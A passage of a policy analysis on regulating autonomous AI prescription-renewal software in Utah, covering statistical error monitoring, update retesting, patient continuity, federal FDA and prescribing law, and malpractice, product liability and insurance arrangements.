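On the other hand, Waymo says the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Human drivers enter construction zones too, and they aren't all banned from freeways as a result. Because of the ban, some of Waymo's passengers will now travel by freeway with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are much safer than people on freeways as well as in cities, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

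The DMV's decision was reasonable as a temporary measure, because the fault kept recurring and most of the service could continue. A ban limited to construction zones would have been less disruptive, but it would have relied on the cars to recognise the zones, which they had failed to do. A restriction like this should come with a test for lifting it, such as requiring the cars to handle several hundred staged road closures correctly.

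The same approach would work for prescriptions. Suppose software makes 15 mistakes in 3,000 renewals, an error rate of 0.5%, but four of those mistakes are among the 100 renewals of blood thinners. Barring the software from renewing blood thinners would affect about 3% of requests and prevent more than a quarter of the mistakes, including some of the most dangerous. Shutting down the service would also take it away from the other 2,900 patients, for whom the error rate is below 0.4%.

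If several companies built their products on the same faulty model, the state might want to stop all of those products from prescribing blood thinners. Under the Cicero Institute's model bill, such a rule would need a two-thirds vote of the board.

### How long a rise in errors can go unnoticed

Anyone on the freeway could see a Waymo drive into a construction zone, but prescribing errors are usually invisible until someone reviews the case. Suppose a service issues 3,000 renewals a month and independent doctors review 150 of them at random. That is 5%, the lower end of the range in Doctronic's final stage. The normal error rate is 1%, and the state suspends the software if the doctors find five or more errors in a month. If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of a suspension in any month is:

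1 − Σ C(150, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(150 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 4

At the normal rate, the doctors find one or two errors in a typical month, and find five or more by chance in about 2% of months. The state would therefore suspend sound software about once every four and a half years, which seems tolerable.

Now suppose an update doubles the error rate to 2%. The doctors find three errors in an average month and reach five in only 18% of months, so the state takes five to six months on average to notice. By then about 160 extra patients have received a wrong decision. The rule is much better at catching a large fault. At an error rate of 5%, the doctors would reach five errors in 87% of months.

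Suspending at four errors instead of five would cut the average delay to about three months. But the state would then suspend sound software about once every 15 months, and officials might start to ignore the alarms.

There are better ways to shorten the delay:

| Monthly check | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 random cases, stop at five errors | 56 months | 5.5 months | About 160 |
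| 150 random cases, running total | 52 months | 4.4 months | About 130 |
| 150 of the 600 riskiest cases, stop at ten errors | 64 months | 2.4 months | About 70 |
| 600 random cases, stop at 12 errors | 51 months | 1.9 months | About 55 |

The running total is a simple form of cumulative sum chart. Each month the regulator adds the number of errors and subtracts two, without letting the total fall below zero, and suspends the software when the total reaches four. Three months with three, four and three errors would trigger a suspension even though no month reached five. This method suspends the software only about a month sooner, because 150 cases contain few errors.

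Reviewing 600 random cases a month works best but takes the most time. At five minutes a case, doctors spend 50 hours on it instead of 12 or 13.

Targeted review gets most of the benefit without any extra work. The example in the table assumes that the riskiest 600 cases contain 60% of the errors and that the doctors review 150 of those cases. Doctronic has promised to have a language model check every patient conversation, and that model could pick out the risky cases. But it might miss the same errors as the first model, or an update might introduce errors in cases that had always been safe, so the doctors should still review some cases at random.

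The doctors who count an AI system's errors shouldn't work for the company that runs it. In Doctronic's pilot they do, and if a fifth error would end the company's authority, they would have a strong reason to see that error as a difference of opinion.

An alarm can be false, so the first response should be modest. Doctors could go back to approving every renewal while independent reviewers quickly examined several hundred recent cases. If they confirmed the higher error rate, the restriction would stay until the company fixed the cause.

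### When the software changes

A faulty update can reach every patient on the same day. Suppose an update stops the software from asking about new painkillers, some of which can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take blood thinners. If the service renews 100 blood thinner prescriptions a month and doctors review 5% at random, they will see about five a month. Most of those patients won't have started a painkiller, so the doctors may not notice the fault for months.

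In its contract, Doctronic promises to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly and says it will use patients' outcomes in training its AI. The contract doesn't require the company to repeat any stage of the trial after an update.

Since 2022 federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A state could similarly let a company add newly discovered drug interactions to its software after a standard test. Replacing the underlying language model should require a new application, because it could change almost anything the software does.

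Software also makes one kind of retest unusually quick. Before releasing an update, the company can run the old and new versions on last month's 3,000 requests and give doctors only the cases in which the two disagree. If there are 40, the doctors can review all of them in an afternoon. This works less well for conversations, because the new version may ask questions that the real patients never answered, so the company would need simulated patients. It could then give the update to 5% of real patients for a few weeks before releasing it to everyone else.

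Strict retesting can also delay the repair of a known fault. A statute could let companies immediately release any change that only makes the software escalate more cases to a doctor, because the worst likely result is that some patients wait for a doctor they didn't need.

When a fault reaches patients, investigators need to know whom it affected. Utah's draft bill would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool is running and who must be told when it fails, according to Nonalgorithmic. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence, so the requirement might not apply to a service like Doctronic, which patients use through a website.

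The draft would also treat anyone with the practical ability to disable such autonomous software as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. A hospital that noticed a fault would then have a strong reason to switch the software off promptly. But some hospitals might avoid the liability by buying software that they can't switch off. The state could prevent this by requiring every hospital that uses autonomous software to be able to switch it off.

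### Patients who depend on the service

Switching the software off can also hurt people. If 9,000 patients each receive 90 days' supply at a time, about 100 of them need a renewal every day. Some can't safely wait. Doctronic's formulary includes the heart drug metoprolol, which can cause chest pain or even a heart attack if a patient stops it suddenly. It also includes antidepressants such as paroxetine, which can cause unpleasant withdrawal symptoms.

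Doctronic's agreement has no notice period and doesn't require the company to warn these patients or find them another prescriber, even if the company itself decides to leave. Pharmacists could give many of them one emergency refill of up to 30 days' supply. Patients in Utah's active pilots can ask for a free video consultation with a doctor at any hour, but they might lose this when their pilot ends.

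For most faults, putting doctors back in charge of approving renewals is therefore safer than closing the service. At five minutes each, 3,000 renewals a month take 250 hours, and a company could easily keep the one or two full-time doctors needed on call. If the service grew to 100,000 renewals a month, it would need more than 50 doctors at short notice. It probably couldn't find them, and the regulator might leave faulty software running because so many people relied on it.

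A statute could prevent this by limiting a service to the number of patients its reserve doctors could handle. It should also require a bond large enough to pay those doctors for 90 days, so that every patient could get one more renewal and have time to find another prescriber even if the company went bankrupt.

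## Which government can grant the authority, and who pays for harm

Utah can promise not to punish a company under state law, but that promise doesn't bind federal officials. Its waivers also don't guarantee that patients injured by the software can collect compensation.

### What federal law requires of a prescriber

The federal prescription rule, reproduced in OpenJurist's *21 USC 353*, covers drugs that are unsafe without the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A pharmacist may dispense them only on that practitioner's written or oral prescription, or as a refill the prescriber has authorised.

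Congress didn't list which professions the phrase covers, and states issue the licences, so its meaning depends on state law. When Idaho let pharmacists prescribe flu drugs, pharmacies could fill those prescriptions without a vote in Congress. A state that fully licensed a software service could argue that the service's prescriptions were valid for the same reason.

A waiver is a weaker basis than a licence. The agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic allows the company's software to authorise renewals, and the state's licensing division promises to "forgo any enforcement action" for unlicensed prescribing. That promise would be unnecessary if Utah had licensed the software. Congress used broader wording for controlled substances, which anyone "licensed, registered, or otherwise permitted" by the state may prescribe, according to a court opinion on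 Justia. A waiver could more easily count as permission than as a licence, but Utah's pilot excludes controlled substances.

Doctronic can also argue that a licensed physician issues every prescription, because her name is on it. This argument is good while she reads each request but much weaker once the software acts alone, because the federal rule refers to a practitioner's supervision and she may not know the patient exists.

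If the argument failed, pharmacists would be at legal risk too. Dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription is a federal crime, even if done in good faith. In *De Freese v. United States*, a jury convicted a doctor and his wife under this rule over sales to a man who had no prescription. Federal officials don't appear to have pursued anyone over Utah's pilot, but a cautious pharmacy chain might still refuse to fill prescriptions from it.

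### When prescribing software is a device

The software may also need federal permission as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals, and must work with medical information about patients or medicine generally. It must also make its recommendations to a health professional, and she must be able to review the basis for them herself so that she doesn't primarily rely on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

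Software that prescribes alone fails both criteria, because no professional receives a recommendation before the decision takes effect. The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). But the guidance keeps the same statutory framework (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and the agency can't remove criteria that Congress wrote.

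The legal status of Doctronic's software could therefore change without any change to its code. In the first stage of the pilot, the company can argue that the program only advises a physician, although it also questions patients directly, which may make it a device from the start. The company cannot make that argument in the second stage. A state that lets software advance to that stage may move it into a category that needs FDA authorisation.

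Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in ASCO AI in Oncology that state sandboxes can waive state requirements but "not federal ones". She asked whether Nolla's acne service is a medical device, whether it had any FDA permission it needed before the pilot began, and whether only a human physician may prescribe the creams. Utah has left these questions to the companies, and its agreements with Doctronic and Nolla make each company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

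### The FDA's silence

According to Bressman, the FDA had made no public comment on Utah's pilot by April 2026, and Doctronic said it hadn't communicated with the agency. In July the company's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said co-founder Adam Oskowitz. The agency had indicated that it would take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, so the question will arise outside Utah too.

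The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI makes the agency's silence harder to interpret. The paper ranks software functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Its examples of fully autonomous functions include "prescribing medication", according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That suggests officials think such software can be a device. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions are devices, or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

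The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would resemble Utah's approach on a national scale.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is working on guidance, but it could take a long time. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance followed years later. Covington points out that the agency made policy in the meantime through decisions on individual products, so the first authorisation of a prescribing agent may matter more than any document. The FDA's leadership is also unsettled. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will be the agency's third head this year.

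A company doesn't have permission just because the FDA hasn't objected, and a later commissioner could order it to stop. Meanwhile, it is hard for anyone else to get the question settled. Only the federal government can sue to enforce the federal food and drug statute, so neither a patient nor Utah's medical board could sue Doctronic for marketing an unauthorised device.

In August, the AMA asked for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* also favours federal regulation of medical AI and proposes a voluntary FDA pathway for autonomous software, with developers responsible for monitoring it after release. But a company that expected to fail the voluntary pathway could skip it and look for a state with easier rules.

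### The Healthy Technology Act

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let AI prescribe if it meets two conditions. It would do so by adding a paragraph to the federal prescription rule that counts such AI as a "practitioner licensed by law" (AGORA, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025). Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 238, on 7 January 2025.

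The first condition is that the AI is "authorized pursuant to a statute of the State involved to prescribe the drug involved". A state could therefore allow software to prescribe statins but not blood thinners. It could also refuse altogether, in which case FDA authorisation alone wouldn't be enough. It is unclear whether a waiver would count, because Utah's AI office grants waivers under a statute that doesn't name Doctronic or any drug.

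The second condition is that the FDA has "approved, cleared, or authorized" the technology under one of four sections of the federal food and drug statute. Three contain the ordinary routes to market: 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification and premarket approval. The fourth covers emergencies and sets a much lower standard than premarket approval. It lets the FDA authorise a product if the agency reasonably believes that the product may be effective and that the likely benefits outweigh the risks.

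The bill doesn't require the FDA to have authorised the software for prescribing. On a literal reading, a program the agency had cleared only to detect irregular heartbeats would meet the second condition, and a carelessly drafted state statute could then let it prescribe antidepressants. Congress could fix this by requiring authorisation for the specific drug and use.

H.R. 238 sets no maximum error rate, no limit on scope and no rule for suspending software that performs badly. The software would presumably lose its status if the state repealed its authority or the FDA withdrew the authorisation, but the bill doesn't specify when either should act. It also doesn't mention liability or change the federal law on controlled substances.

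Another gap is whether states may set a stricter standard than the FDA's. Federal law already stops states from adding their own safety requirements to some medical devices. If a state required FDA-approved software to stop 95% of unsafe renewals, the company could argue that federal law overrides the requirement. The state would reply that it was deciding who may prescribe, as it always has. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that allows states to set higher standards.

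Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* suggests that the bill could displace programmes like Utah's. It would probably displace those without FDA authorisation, since a court would be reluctant to accept software as a practitioner when it failed one of Congress's two conditions. But states would still decide whether to allow AI prescribing, so the bill wouldn't create a national right to do it.

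The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), and Bressman wrote in April 2026 that it was still there. It doesn't appear to have moved since, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Bressman thinks the bill's existence suggests that the law is unsettled. That is weak evidence, since any member can introduce a bill, and this one's stated purpose is to "clarify" the law. The wording of the existing statute is a better reason to doubt that the law is settled.

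### The executive order on state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to look for state AI laws that obstruct a uniform national policy. The agencies may respond with lawsuits or pressure over funding. The order doesn't repeal states' authority over medical practice or prescribing, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Quarles warns that federal officials might still see permissions like Utah's as the kind of fragmentation the order opposes.

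The federal government seems unlikely to prioritise challenging Utah, because Utah is removing restrictions on AI and the executive order favours fewer restrictions. Illinois's ban on AI therapy is a more obvious target. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, so the government would have to persuade a court that an existing federal law conflicts with the statute, or ask Congress to pass a new law.

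### Malpractice and product liability

To win a malpractice case, a patient must usually show that a professional owed her a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and injured her as a result. This test works when a doctor has read the file and missed a warning. If software renewed her prescription on its own, the named physician may never have seen the request, the software can't be a defendant, and the company may deny that it is a health care provider.

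Utah's draft bill would remove that last defence for anyone who can in practice switch the software off. This would help patients prove that somebody owed them a duty, but it may also give companies the protections that doctors have, such as the limits Utah and many other states place on malpractice damages for pain and suffering.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. A patient can argue that the design was unsafe or the warnings were inadequate. Courts have often been unsure whether software is a product, but they may be growing more willing to treat it as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that product liability claims over a chatbot app could proceed where they concerned the app's design.

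Liability under product law can depend on how safe a design is overall, while malpractice depends on the care a doctor took with a particular patient. Suppose software wrongly renews one blood thinner prescription in 1,000 and doctors wrongly renew three. A patient who bleeds after the software's mistake can show that the decision was wrong, but the company can reply that its design is safer than the alternative. A doctor can't defend a careless decision by citing her excellent average. If only product law applied, the company might owe nothing for a mistake that a doctor would have to pay for.

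FDA approval could make it even harder for injured patients to get compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device with premarket approval. The Court had decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't give a manufacturer this protection. The products that pass the most demanding federal review are therefore often the hardest to sue over. A state that lets AI systems practise on the basis of FDA approval should provide another source of compensation.

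### Doctronic's terms of service

Doctronic's agreement with Utah preserves any legal remedy a patient has, but the company tried to remove most of it through its terms of service. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy quoted a clause saying that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also said the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

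A patient who renewed three drugs every 90 days at $4 a renewal would pay about $24 in six months, so her limit would be $200. Treating a serious bleed in hospital costs thousands of dollars. The terms also undermined Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its software, because such insurance normally pays only what the company legally owes.

A court might have refused to enforce the waivers. California's Supreme Court struck down a hospital's liability waiver in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* in 1963, partly because patients who need care are in no position to bargain. But a patient who reads that she can't sue may never ask a lawyer whether that is true.

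The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver without replacing it. For AI renewals, it also wanted to delete the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and lift the damages limit. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The office was right, but the state should have read the terms before the first patient accepted them.

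The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy required Nolla to submit its terms before launch. It also prohibits the company from limiting its liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" that the software's outputs cause. However, another clause in Nolla's agreement protects patients less clearly than Doctronic's agreement does. It preserves remedies for people who are "physically harmed", except in matters "related to the relief granted". If a patient tried to use the lack of a licence as evidence of negligence, Nolla could argue that the exception prevents it. The state could delete the exception.

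Under Utah's AI statute, the mitigation agreement that grants a waiver can also include restitution to users, according to National Law Review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such term. It requires the company to cover claims against the AI office and the licensing division, but sets no minimum amount of insurance for claims by patients.

### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Utah has promised not to discipline Doctronic's "named prescriber", the doctor whose name is on thousands of decisions she didn't make. Few doctors would accept that role without that protection. The promise doesn't protect her from lawsuits or federal law, and Sheppard Mullin advises providers to consider their own legal exposure, since how responsibility is divided between AI and clinicians is still unsettled.

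The protection applies only if the named doctor "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". She may lose it by taking a pharmacist's call about a dangerous renewal. Doctronic can send such calls to other physicians, but the state shouldn't give her a reason to avoid problems. It could protect her for decisions she didn't see and hold her responsible for how she responds to those she did.

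In Fortune (2026), the AMA's John Whyte said medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". A named doctor who doesn't know the case adds very little of any of these. Since 2019, the AMA's own policy has held that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and system failure, and that they should accept this liability and carry suitable insurance.

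The maker of IDx-DR has done this for its eye test. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes the autonomous diabetic eye examination as a precedent for liability as well as regulation. An insurer can estimate the cost of IDx-DR's mistakes fairly well because the software does one task and a trial measured how often it misses the disease, but nobody has comparable figures for an agent that manages heart failure.

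### Insurance as a threshold

A legislature could make insurance a condition of the authority and let insurers decide how much evidence they need. Insurers would have their own money at stake, and could raise premiums after a bad update without waiting for an official to prove a violation. The AI company would also have to pay for harm caused by faults that no examiner had thought to test for.

Full liability could hold the company to a lower error rate than a trial can measure. Suppose each serious injury costs $500,000 and the company charges $4 a renewal. If it had to pay for every injury it caused, it would lose money unless it injured fewer than one patient per 125,000 renewals. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 375,000 renewals without a serious injury to show that the rate was that low.

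In practice, companies pay for only a small share of the injuries they cause. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert et al., 2000) found that 97% of patients injured by negligent care didn't sue. If only 3% of the patients injured by the software collected compensation, the company could injure one patient in every 3,750 renewals and still cover the payments. Many of the other injured patients wouldn't know the software was to blame. A state that checked hospital records for such harm could also tell those patients they might have a claim.

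Rare injuries are also hard to insure. A service that issued 36,000 renewals a year and injured one patient for every 125,000 renewals would injure someone about every three and a half years. An insurer couldn't learn much from so few claims, so it would have to guess the premium or rely on the same trials as the regulator. A new company might also expect to be sold or closed before the first large claim arrived.

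The worst case is a fault that injures many people at once. If a bad update caused 20 injuries at $500,000 each, claims would total $10 million. The $3 million of cover that the Cicero Institute suggests would pay less than a third of that, and a start-up probably couldn't pay the rest. The required cover should grow with the number of patients, as Cicero's August draft provides.

The insurance should also last longer than the company. Many malpractice policies cover only claims that patients make while the policy is in force. If a drug slowly damages a man's kidneys and the company closes before he finds out, there may be no policy left to pay him. A statute could require the company to buy cover for late claims before it treats anyone.

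Some legislatures may prefer to reduce companies' liability in return for precautions. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, for example, gives developers a legal defence if they adopt certain safety protocols. According to *Governing AI for Mental Health*, the law covers how licensed professionals were involved in development but doesn't define meaningful involvement, so a developer can satisfy it with very little. For prescribing software, any such protection should depend on measured results, and someone would still need to compensate injured patients.

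The federal vaccine injury programme uses a tax on each dose to compensate injured people, who don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A levy on each AI renewal could work the same way and would keep paying after a company failed. But if every company paid the same amount, careful companies would help pay for injuries caused by careless ones, so the levy should rise with the number of injuries that independent reviewers attribute to each company's software.
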